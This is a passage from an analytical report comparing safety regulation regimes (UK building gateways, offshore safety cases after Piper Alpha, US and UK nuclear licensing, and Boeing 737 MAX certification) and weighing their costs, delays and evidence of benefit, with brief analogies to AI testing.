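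Approval with requirements is more worrying, because the developer can start building with part of the design unsettled. Of the new-building applications that the firms had helped to assess, 31% won approval with requirements and 23% won outright approval. Roe replied that nobody may occupy the building until the developer has met the requirements, which makes ignoring them expensive. This protects the residents, but a developer who gets a detail wrong may have to tear out finished work, the kind of rework that gateway 2 was meant to prevent.

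Gateway 3 should show how often that happens. But BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026) reported in November that no new building with gateway 2 approval had an active gateway 3 application, so nobody has yet been able to compare the approved designs with the completed buildings.

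## Offshore oil safety cases after Piper Alpha

Britain's offshore oil industry went through a similar change thirty years before the gateways, also after a fire. On 6 July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, restarted a pump without knowing that the previous shift had removed its safety valve. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. PRESSING CAMPAIGN TO IMPROVE OFFSHORE SAFETY* (1994), the permit system that should have warned them had failed at the shift change. Condensate, a light liquid fuel, leaked and exploded, disabling the control room and the main power supply. The fire then burst a pipeline carrying gas from a neighbouring platform. The fire killed 167 men. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers' article *Process Safety*, most of them died in the living quarters.

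Hansard (1990) records that the government set up a public inquiry under Lord Cullen a week after the disaster and published his report in November 1990. Cullen's main recommendation was that operators write a safety case for every installation and submit it to the regulator. The older rules prescribed particular equipment and procedures. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp point out in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that these rules gave companies little reason to study how their own platforms might fail. Responsibility for offshore safety also moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

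### What an offshore safety case contains

The operator must show that it has identified the major hazards, such as fires, explosions and loss of stability, and has taken suitable measures against them. The safety case must describe a temporary refuge for the crew, the means of escape, and the management system, including the permits for maintenance work. It must also show that the risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice means that the operator keeps adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be out of proportion to the risk it removes.

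Oil & Gas Journal describes how the oil company Amerada Hess did this for a floating production vessel. Its engineers studied 36 ways oil or gas could escape, including equipment failures and mistakes in changing filters. They also studied what a crane might drop, and concluded that only a load landing on the flexible pipes below could threaten the vessel. The company added fire protection to the tanks that separate oil from gas, and rerouted the crane loads. It then judged that further upgrades would reduce the risk too little to justify their cost.

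Developers of driverless cars and AI models have since adopted the safety case format, but oil companies had an advantage because their engineers already knew a good deal about how gas burns and steel weakens.

### How existing platforms kept working

The platforms were already producing oil, unlike a new tower block waiting at gateway 2. Their operators had until 30 November 1993 to submit safety cases, and could keep working for two years while HSE assessed the cases. After 30 November 1995, running an installation without an accepted case was illegal. Tony Barrell, head of HSE's offshore division, explained in Oil & Gas Journal's *DEADLINES SET FOR NEW U.K. OFFSHORE SAFETY RULES* that the two years were for assessing the cases and agreeing any improvements, not for late submissions.

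The arrangement kept the cost of delay low. Closing a hypothetical platform that sells 30,000 barrels a day at £10 a barrel for two years would hold back about £219 million of sales, although the eventual loss would be smaller because the oil would still be in the ground. However, the crews had to go on living and working on platforms with unrepaired faults.

HSE gave each safety case to a case manager, who raised concerns with the operator in written "issue notes". HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) counted 13 notes by March 1995 that operators had to resolve before acceptance, and 575 more that might prevent acceptance. For example, HSE questioned whether the crew of one drilling rig could reach the rear lifeboats during a fire, and the owner promised heat protection along the route. Another owner withdrew its rig's safety case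 and stopped offering that rig for work in British waters.

In a sample HSE analysed, about 10% of notes led to tangible safety improvements, while the rest led operators to clarify their arguments or send more information. HSE said operators had already fixed many problems because they knew an inspector would read the case. Shell's experience supports this. The company told Oil & Gas Journal that preparing its safety cases had identified an average of about £20 million of remedial work per installation. By comparison, HSE's examples of major changes prompted by its own assessments cost between £10,000 and £8 million.

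The assessments ran late at first. By the end of March 1995, 16 months after the submission deadline, HSE had completed 92 of the 118 assessments planned for that date and had accepted 89 cases. Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, reported that HSE had accepted 225 cases by the November deadline and refused none. HSE therefore accepted 136 cases in the last eight months, about three times the earlier monthly rate.

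Some of those assessments must have been nearly finished in March. But Baily, who worked for HSE, also acknowledged that operators had not had time to complete all the necessary improvements, and that HSE had accepted many cases based on a programme of future work. An accepted safety case could therefore include safety improvements that had not yet been made to the platform.

### Where the money went

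HSE hired researchers from Aberdeen University to find out what the rules had cost. They surveyed 16 oil and gas operators and five drilling rig owners, and obtained cost figures for 19 of the 21 companies. Scaling these up to the whole industry, they estimated that the rules had cost between £1,189 million and £1,355 million by the end of 1995, at 1995 prices. The estimate was near the bottom of the range that HSE's economists had forecast for the same period, £1,228 million to £2,048 million.

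The 19 companies' own figures show what the money bought. They include some spending that the companies still only planned for 1995.

| Spending by 19 companies, 1992–1995 | £ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing safety cases | 134.5 | 14% |
| Physical changes to installations | 779.6 | 80% |
| Management systems, safety staff and training | 56.7 | 6% |
| Other | 0.3 | under 0.1% |
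| Total | 971.0 | 100% |

For every £1 companies spent on checking, by preparing safety cases, they spent almost £6 on remedial changes to their installations. Temporary refuges alone cost £201.7 million, and moving or separating living quarters cost another £120.5 million. The gap was wider at Shell, where each safety case cost £1 million to £1.5 million to prepare, compared with the £20 million of remedial work.

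The figure of more than £1 billion for the industry's spending on safety evaluation therefore mostly covers refuges, gas detectors and fireproofing. Preparing the same cases at half the price would have saved the companies only 7% of the total. To save much more, they would have had to leave some hazards in place or find cheaper ways to remove them.

The same figures also count against Wilson's argument that AI testing is too cheap to slow anyone down. An oil company that budgeted only for writing the safety case would have left out most of the cost. Calling the rest of the spending "remedial" doesn't prove that it was worthwhile, since a regulator can demand a wall that isn't worth building, so each change needs its own comparison of cost and risk.

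The 14% share for preparing safety cases is probably too low, because only six of the oil companies counted senior managers' time. The researchers thought the industry might have spent about £100 million more on that time. Even if all of it went on preparing safety cases, preparation would still be only about a fifth of the total. The survey also left out HSE's own costs and had no separate entry for production lost during the work.

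The companies might have spent some of the £1.2 billion or more even without the safety case rules, but it is hard to know how much. They had already spent £877.7 million on safety between 1988 and 1992, including £465.4 million on emergency shutdown valves, which a separate 1989 rule required. HSE excluded the valves from the cost of the safety case rules, but many companies said they could not cleanly separate the rest from their own response to the disaster. However, companies had made some of their earlier changes because they expected the rules.

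Safety changes can cost less while an installation is still being designed. BP's Miller platform was in development when the Cullen report came out, and the company put the cost of its extra safety measures at £50 million, about 4% of the £1.3 billion project. HSE therefore asked for a safety case at the design stage of new installations, but some of the first 13 arrived too late to influence the design much. A detailed safety case requires a detailed design, which is expensive to change.

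### Savings, modelled deaths and leaks

The companies reported less than £20 million in savings from the rules between 1988 and 1995. All of them also reported benefits they could not price, such as fewer accidents and less lost production. HSE had not expected large savings so soon. Its economists had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over the 15 years to 2006, against costs of about £1.6 billion to £2.4 billion.

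Only £1.1 billion of the forecast benefit came from a lower risk of catastrophe, less than the lowest estimate of the cost. The rest was to come from better management preventing ordinary accidents. The companies spent most of their money on equipment, much of it for rare fires and explosions, although most of the forecast benefit depended on changes in management, which cost far less. Most of the managers interviewed also thought that the changes in attitudes and procedures mattered more than the hardware. If they were right, these changes may have brought the largest benefit for the least money, but nobody had measured that benefit by 1995.

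HSE tried to estimate the number of lives saved, using 13 safety cases that gave risk figures for before and after the remedial work. The expected number of deaths on the installations they covered fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. One of them, which dated from 1978, had an initial risk of about 1 in 250 per person per year.

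The operators and their contractors modelled these risks, and the lower figure assumes that the operators finish the work. The operators were also modifying the three old platforms for commercial reasons, so the safety case rules were not the only cause of the reduction. Baily later presented this prediction for 13 installations as an industry-wide result, writing that the regime "had" reduced average individual risk by about 70%.

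The number of deaths may also be too high. HSE's total of 4 matches the result of multiplying the risk on each installation by twice the number of people on board, to include crew members on leave. But HSE defined the risk as that of a person exposed continuously. If the operators calculated it that way, the doubling counts every place on board twice, and expected deaths fell from about 2 a year to 0.6. The percentage reduction is the same either way.

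Leak records give some evidence about what happened afterwards. Acheampong and colleagues found that oil and gas releases, which can lead to fires like the one on Piper Alpha, fell by 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, or about 40% over the whole period. Their estimate allows for each installation's type, age, location and water depth.

The researchers attributed the fall to the commitment of operators and the regulator, but their data cannot establish the cause. When they added the oil price to the model, the estimated fall shrank to 0.8% a year and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The data begin after the rules came into force, so they could not compare the periods before and after, and they did not know how much each operator had spent on safety. A steady decline would be expected if safety cases worked, but better technology could also have produced it.

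### Longer documents and the 2020 review

Managers complained about paperwork from the beginning. Many told the Aberdeen researchers that the process was too bureaucratic and inflexible. Drilling companies objected that the rules addressed the dangers of large production platforms, and one complained that it had to write separate safety cases for rigs of identical design. Only a minority of managers thought the changes in safety management had made their operations more efficient.

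Safety cases later grew longer. Shell's first ones ran to 300 or 400 pages, but *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) describes documents of 800 to 1,000 pages. The number of regulations had risen from 17 to 41. Thompson and Taylor both work for a safety consultancy, so they had no obvious interest in making the paperwork sound useless. They blamed the requirement that each case contain everything the regulator's specialists might want, down to details of windows and washing facilities. They wanted to keep the regime but give crews a much shorter version of the safety case.

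A crew can hardly follow a safety case that it cannot use. Baily warned in 1996 that offshore practice could easily drift from the accepted case, which onshore consultants and project teams had often written. HSE (2025) still listed failure to comply with the safety case as a shortcoming, particularly on installations near the end of their lives.

The government rewrote the rules in 2015 to meet a European directive, and HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020) recommended keeping them. In its survey, 95% of industry respondents, 86% of workers' representatives and 93% of inspectors agreed that the regime was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. The industry's approval is striking because companies pay for the system, but these are only opinions, collected by the agency that enforces the rules. Respondents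 also said that the new requirements had made safety cases longer and more repetitive.

HSE estimated the one-off cost of switching from the previous rules to the 2015 version at about £43 million, £23 million below its forecast. About half of the difference arose because there were 66 fewer installations than expected. The estimate excludes the cost of the earlier rules, and HSE did not assess continuing costs, so the review cannot show whether the benefits of the regime as a whole cover its costs.

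### Hopkins's argument against a strict cost-benefit test

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins wrote *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation* (2013) for the US Chemical Safety Board after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. American agencies proposing a new rule had to show that its benefits justified its costs. Hopkins argued that they could not do this for safety cases because they could not complete the first step, counting the disasters prevented.

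The North Sea record suggests, but does not establish, that the safety case regimes Britain and Norway introduced prevented disasters. A Norwegian rig capsized in 1980, killing 123 people, and Piper Alpha followed in 1988. At that rate, about six more such disasters would have been expected in the next 25 years, but there were none. If two disasters fall at random within 33 years, the chance that both fall in the first eight is about 6% (8/33 squared), just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Hopkins also mentions a Norwegian platform that sank in 1991 with nobody on board. If that counts as a disaster, the chance that at least two of the three fall in the first eight years is about 15%.

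The European Commission had tried to get around the small numbers by using injury and death rates. Because these had fallen by half in Britain, it assumed that safety cases would halve the cost of major accidents. Hopkins objected that injury rates mostly reflect everyday hazards, and that companies have often had very low rates just before a disaster. The objection is strong, because a company can keep workers from slipping on stairs and still have a gas valve that fails to close.

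Putting a price on lives also produces calculations that are almost entirely about oil and equipment, although most people would say that the main purpose of the rules is to keep crews alive. The Commission cited a British value of $2.4 million per life, at which the deaths on Piper Alpha would come to about $400 million. Hopkins put the cost of the Deepwater Horizon spill at $40 billion, a hundred times as much.

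Hopkins therefore wanted to justify safety cases by appealing to values. He argued that companies that create a risk of pollution should pay to prevent it, and that a disaster that kills many people at once harms society more than the same number of separate deaths. He also argued that if major accidents result from criminal negligence, the public has a right to protection whatever the cost. Hopkins mentions, without endorsing it, a rule of thumb that squares the number of deaths, which would make the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha count as 167 times worse than 167 separate deaths. An analyst could make almost any offshore safety rule pass or fail a cost-benefit test by choosing whether to square the deaths.

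The argument is convincing about the limits of the data but less helpful on how much to spend on safety, because a right to protection whatever the cost gives an operator no reason to stop adding fire walls. The safety case rules are less absolute. They require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so an engineer still has to compare the cost of another wall with the risk it would remove. Hopkins's values can support a decision to require safety cases, but 80% of the surveyed companies' spending went on physical changes, and operators had to make that comparison for each platform.

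## Nuclear power plants and changing safety rules

In the 1970s American regulators repeatedly added safety requirements to nuclear plants that were already under construction. North Sea operators could keep selling oil while they made the changes their safety cases called for, but the owner of a half-built plant had no electricity to sell and paid interest on everything spent so far. The cost of those plants is the best evidence for the view that safety rules make technology slow and expensive to develop.

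### Costs and construction times

A plant's *overnight cost* is the cost of building it, excluding interest, as if it were finished in a single night. It lets analysts compare the labour, materials and equipment that went into plants with very different construction times. The table uses figures from the US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), which covers 75 plants and gives overnight costs in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity. A large plant has a capacity of about a million kilowatts, so $623 per kilowatt means about $623 million.

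| Construction began | Plants | Cost forecast at start | Actual cost | Months forecast at start | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

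Overnight cost rose almost fourfold in eight years, and construction took 41 months longer. Electricity companies were slow to adjust their forecasts. Those that started building in 1974–75 expected to pay $615 per kilowatt, slightly less than plants started eight years earlier actually cost.

The improvement in the last row may not be real. The agency left out plants due to open after 1986, so a plant started at the end of 1976 could appear only if its owner expected to finish it within ten years. Eight of the later plants were also only about 90% complete, and the agency counted the latest forecasts for them as actual figures.

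### How a new rule reaches a half-built plant

In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire disabled emergency cooling equipment at one reactor because cables for the main and backup systems ran close together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, issued fire guidelines in 1976 and a binding rule for operating plants in 1980, and held plants under construction to similar standards. One way to comply was to put a three-hour fire barrier between the two sets of cables. Another was to keep them 20 feet apart with nothing flammable in between, and to install fire detectors and automatic sprinklers.

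Moving a cable 20 feet is easy on a drawing, but in a half-built plant engineers have to find a new route and check that it doesn't run into pipes or weaken a wall. Workers then take out finished cable trays, drill through hardened concrete and install everything again, and inspectors repeat their checks. Other crews may have to wait until the room is free. The owner can pay them to stand idle, or lay them off and later pay to hire replacements.

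In an invented example, the owner has spent $1 billion at 8% interest when the cable rule arrives. The new cable routes and barriers would have cost $5 million in a plant that existed only on paper. Removing finished work now costs another $3 million, and 300 electricians wait 60 days for new drawings at $400 a day each, which adds $7.2 million. If the plant opens six months late, the extra interest is $40 million. The rule therefore costs about $55 million instead of $5 million. If the cables were off the critical path, it would cost about $15 million. (AI developers face a similar cost when a pause in training leaves their chips idle.)

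Long projects also run into more new rules, and each new rule makes them longer. Suppose a plant would take 60 months to build under fixed rules, and a new rule arrives every 12 months. If each rule adds three months, total construction time T is 60 + 3 × (T ÷ 12), or 80 months. If each rule adds six months, T is 120 months. Doubling the delay per rule triples the total delay from 20 months to 60, because more rules arrive during the extra time.

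Interest contributed less to the real rise in cost than the cable example suggests. Including interest, the total cost of a plant in 1982 dollars rose from about $700 to $3,100 per kilowatt, and the Energy Information Administration attributed about three-quarters of the increase to overnight cost, which excludes interest. Inflation exceeded interest rates in five of the years between 1971 and 1981, so borrowing was cheap in real terms. Interest looks much larger when measured in the dollars that owners actually paid. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) puts it at about 65% of the total cost of plants started in the mid-1970s, up from about 35% a decade earlier.

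The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to more rules. In March 1979 a valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The NRC then required instruments that showed whether such valves had closed and whether the reactor's water was close to boiling. Owners also had to review their control rooms and build emergency centres.

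Construction practices also changed. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, the NRC's quality standards had already grown more specific during the 1970s, covering steps such as pouring concrete and testing steel reinforcing bars. After the accident, builders had to document more of this work, and NRC inspectors stationed permanently on site monitored construction.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier and took 2.2 times as long to build, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, by the think tank AEI. AEI attributes the extra cost to rework and redesign.

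The Three Mile Island accident surely caused some of the difference, but the comparison exaggerates its effect. Slow projects were more likely to be unfinished when the accident happened in March 1979, so the unfinished reactors would have been slower and more expensive than average even if the NRC had changed nothing. Costs were also rising before the accident. Plants started in 1968–69 took an average of 107 months, so a typical one was complete by 1978, yet they cost 70% more than plants started two years earlier.

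### The dispute over regulation's share

The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, blamed regulation for nearly all of the rise in plant costs. In the 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option*, Cohen argued that tighter rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, not counting inflation. By this estimate, longer construction times doubled the cost during the 1970s, and extra labour and materials doubled it again.

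Costs did rise about that much. Energy Information Administration figures show a 4.4-fold rise in total real cost for a slightly earlier set of plants. But Cohen attributes the whole increase to regulation, so the method cannot separate the cost of a new fire rule from the cost of a badly run building site.

The Energy Information Administration tried to separate the causes statistically. With other factors held constant, overnight cost rose by about 9% for each year that construction started later. The agency presumed that this reflected the rules in force when construction started, minus any savings as the industry gained experience. Each 1% increase in construction time was also associated with a 1.2% increase in overnight cost. An increase of 9% a year doubles the cost over eight years, and the lengthening of construction from 91 to 132 months would add another 56%. Multiplied together,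 the two effects give a threefold rise, which is most of the fourfold rise in the table.

Neither effect measures regulation alone. The agency had tried counting regulations, but the count rose so steadily that it predicted costs no better than the date did. Any other factor that got worse each year would therefore look like regulation. But if builders were learning from experience, the 9% understates what the rules added. Construction time is just as ambiguous, because both rule changes and poor management lengthen a project. The agency said it could not separate the two with its data.

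It did find strong evidence that management mattered. Electricity companies that managed construction themselves built plants for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager, and their costs fell with experience. Both groups worked under the same federal rules, so the gap comes from differences between builders, though the companies that managed their own projects may have been more capable to begin with.

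Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compared each one in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, made up 72% of the cost increase, although the reactor design had stayed the same.

This shows that most of the money did not go on extra safety equipment. Regulation could still be the cause, because indirect costs include redrawing plans and documenting welds. They also include hiring more supervisors for a project that is late because of its own mistakes. In 1988, the government database behind the figures listed several causes, including new rules, owners' reactions to them, constant redesign and low morale, but did not include estimates of how much each had contributed.

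The researchers then built a more detailed model of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the rise to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work, and another 30% to research and development, mainly a new design. That leaves about 40% for problems such as falling morale and missing tools.

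The 30% is not regulation's share of the 1970s increase, because about four-fifths of the rise in containment cost came after 1987 and the building's direct cost was only 3–4% of the cost of a plant. The split also depends on the researchers' judgement about what caused each change. For example, they counted the new design as research and development. The design separated the steel shell from the concrete so that air could cool the reactor in an emergency without an operator's help, and the steel had to be five times as thick. An analyst could reasonably call that a safety cost, though Westinghouse also wanted a simpler plant.

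Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40% and the amount of concrete by 50%. Productivity fell far less in construction generally. The steepest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, which suggests that the new rules contributed. But in a survey, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, the work areas were overcrowded or crews' schedules clashed. Those sound like management failures, although a late change to the drawings could cause all of them.

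Changing rules probably caused a large part of the rise, but none of these methods can reliably measure how much. Cohen's fourfold increase is too high as an estimate of regulation's effect because it leaves almost none of the rise to be explained by management, and the 35% gap between builders is hard to explain without differences in management.

Even a reliable estimate of what the rules cost would not show whether they were worth it, because that also depends on the accidents they prevented. Suppose the rules caused half of the rise in overnight cost between the 1966–67 plants and the 1974–75 plants, or about $860 million for a million-kilowatt plant. If a severe accident costs $100 billion, the rules would have to prevent one for every 116 plants to break even, ignoring interest and the delay before any accident. Eash-Gates and colleagues had cost data for 107 American plants, so the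 rules would need to prevent roughly one such accident among them.

Nobody knows whether they did. Cohen thought the harm went beyond the added expense, because expensive nuclear plants led electricity companies to burn more coal, and the resulting air pollution kills people even when coal plants run normally.

### Countries where costs rose less

Reactor costs differ widely between countries, which suggests that safety rules do not inevitably make reactors expensive. The MIT Climate Portal reports that China, South Korea, India and Russia consistently build plants for well under $3,000 per kilowatt. The estimate for two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had reached $11,000 per kilowatt before construction was finished.

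AEI concludes from the international record that rising costs are not inherent in nuclear construction, and that their best-documented cause in the United States is applying new rules to unfinished plants. A 1984 comparison of the United States and France fits this explanation. It attributes part of the difference between the two countries to the morale of American workers, who faced continual delays.

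Foreign costs are difficult to use as evidence about regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that independently verified cost figures from China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing. Wages also differ between countries, and in these three the same engineering company has often led one project after another. Research on France found that costs fell when the same firm repeated the same reactor model, although French costs had risen overall. If a country has both one experienced builder and stable rules, researchers cannot tell from its costs alone which of the two kept them down.

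In the United States, costs rose as each of the four most common standard designs was repeated, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Plants of the same design still had different owners, sites and construction dates, so new rules or inexperienced owners could have cancelled out the savings from experience.

Vogtle is a better test of stable rules, because its owners obtained a single licence to build and operate the new reactors before the main construction began. Its estimated cost still rose from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2017, so settling the rules in advance was not enough to keep costs down. At Vogtle and a similar project in South Carolina, workers installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's planning guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. The industry had barely built a reactor in decades, and Eash-Gates and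 colleagues mention skill gaps and extra quality checks as possible causes of the slow work.

The law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* says that British authorities imposed some protections at Hinkley Point C that similar reactors in France and Finland did not need. This suggests that Britain requires more than the design needs to be safe, at least by French and Finnish standards. But both foreign reactors also ran late and over budget, so dropping the British additions would not by itself have made Hinkley Point C cheap.

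### Licensing deadlines in the United States

Recent reforms were mainly meant to speed up approval. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that set an 18-month deadline for decisions on licences to build and operate reactors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order also gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to rewrite its rules.

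In March the NRC said that it was on target (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By May it had finalised five of 27 planned rules and proposed another seven (NRC, 2026). By early July it had also issued a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, later told reporters that some final rules would miss the deadline, but denied that the agency was rushing its work (POWER Magazine).

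Some of the changes save time without reducing the amount of checking. Opponents of a reactor can demand a hearing, which used to wait until NRC staff had finished their technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reported that hearings will now run alongside the review, and that the NRC aims to finish most of them in about a year. Another new rule lets applicants reuse safety evidence from demonstration reactors that the Energy or War Department has already authorised (NRC). This avoids repeated work, but makes the NRC more dependent on the quality of that department's review.

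Other changes narrow the scope of safety reviews. The NRC's independent committee of reactor experts will concentrate on new designs and issues that matter most for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Like the British rules for checking bridges, this matches effort to risk, but it works only if someone correctly identifies the risky parts beforehand.

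The NRC also plans to reconsider its radiation standards, including the rule that exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable". Unlike a faster decision on the same design, looser standards could cut the cost of shielding and other equipment. They could also expose workers to higher doses.

The first measured results are review times. The NRC approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The 14 months run from July 2025, two months after the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, submitted its application. In November the NRC approved four gas-cooled reactors for the chemical company Dow in Texas, on an 18-month schedule (World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit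 for Texas SMR plant* (2026)).

The NRC also renewed the Robinson plant's licence in under 12 months, its fastest renewal so far. However, POWER Magazine reported that the agency had sped up some renewals partly by writing shorter environmental assessments instead of full impact statements. For those renewals, some of the time saved came from doing less checking.

Neither new project has started construction. The Tennessee Valley Authority has not announced a start date and is still negotiating over who will share the cost. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. For now, funding and unfinished design work are delaying these projects more than the NRC is, much as thousands of English flats remain unbuilt despite having approval.

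Faster approval is also worth much less than faster construction. If a hypothetical owner has spent $100 million on design at 8% interest, getting approval four months early saves about $2.7 million in interest. Once the owner has spent $5 billion on construction, avoiding a four-month delay saves about $133 million. Both figures leave out the value of the electricity. The construction times in the table are counted from the start of work on the site, so faster initial approval would not have shortened any of them.

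Both projects will need a separate operating licence before they can run, as the plants of the 1970s did, so the NRC could still find a problem after the builders have poured the concrete. Since the 1980s, its *backfitting* rule has offered some protection. Before imposing most new requirements on a plant that already has a construction permit, the NRC must show that they would make it substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost. The rule has exceptions, including for changes needed to keep the plant adequately safe. It addresses the problem behind the Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island rework more directly than an 18-month deadline does, but too few companies have built reactors since then to show how well it works.

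### The British review

Britain started changing its nuclear safety rules later but has attempted broader changes. The government asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a review. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It blamed overlapping regulators, decisions out of proportion to the risk and laws that put procedure ahead of results. It acknowledged that regulation was "not the only factor" and also blamed the industry, where companies face little competition and so have little reason to cut costs or challenge excessive demands.

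Two of Fingleton's proposals would change how companies use safety cases. He wanted the government, instead of each regulator, to define how much risk is tolerable, which would help engineers decide when risks are "as low as reasonably practicable". He also wanted the safety case to become a working document for the plant's operator again. Offshore crews with 1,000-page safety cases may have a similar problem.

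The UK government accepted all the recommendations and promised to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, starting with a single lead regulator for each project (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*). It also wants to shorten the assessment of a new reactor design to two years (Bradstock, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, 2026). In September 2026, the nuclear regulator told ministers that it had revised its guidance to encourage clearer and more proportionate safety cases (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026).

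Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that a think tank had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), University of Sussex researchers Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone object to the whole programme, arguing that it rests on assumption instead of evidence, plays down the safety risks and never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives.

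The review took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given, so it could not answer the question about alternatives. The objection about evidence is partly fair. Britain does have both high costs and complicated rules, but the American studies had far more data and still could not separate the effects of regulation from those of management. Better evidence would come from recording who asked for each design change at Hinkley Point C and its successor, Sizewell C, when they asked for it, and how much finished work it undid. The Energy Information Administration called for similar records in 1986.

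## Boeing 737 MAX certification

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had certified the aircraft in March 2017. Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

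The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general used milder language in a 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, but also found serious gaps in the FAA's review of MCAS.

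### How an airliner gets its certificate

A manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which rules apply to the design and how it will show that the aircraft meets each one. Its engineers then carry out the calculations, ground tests and test flights. FAA pilots join the flights that count towards certification only after the agency has issued a *type inspection authorisation*, which it can do in stages. If the design meets the rules, the FAA issues a *type certificate*. A separate group at the FAA decides how much training pilots will need.

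The FAA lets certain Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, approve much of the certification work on its behalf. This avoids the shortage of inspectors that delayed English tower blocks, and it means that engineers who know the aircraft well do the checks. But Boeing pays these engineers, so they can face pressure not to delay the aircraft. The House committee cites a draft internal survey in which 43% of responding FAA employees thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

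The MAX was the 12th version derived from the original 737, which the FAA certified in 1967. For a new version, the manufacturer applies for an amended type certificate. Broadly, it must show that the changed parts, and any others the changes affect, meet current rules. Other parts can keep meeting older rules, which saves redesign and testing. Airlines save money too, because pilots of the previous version have to learn only the differences.

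Deciding how far the effects of a change reach is difficult. The inspector general found that FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing models, a category that includes MCAS.

### How MCAS became more powerful

The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and mounted further forward and higher, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

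Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. It acted only if both the wing's angle to the oncoming air and the force of the turn were unusually high, and it moved the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds after test flights revealed a similar problem there. A stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. They also dropped the force condition, since slow flight doesn't produce much force. This meant that a single faulty angle sensor could set off MCAS, although the aircraft had two.

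Aviation rules allow a failure that would destroy an airliner no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as less serious because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Relying on one sensor was acceptable only if this assumption was right.

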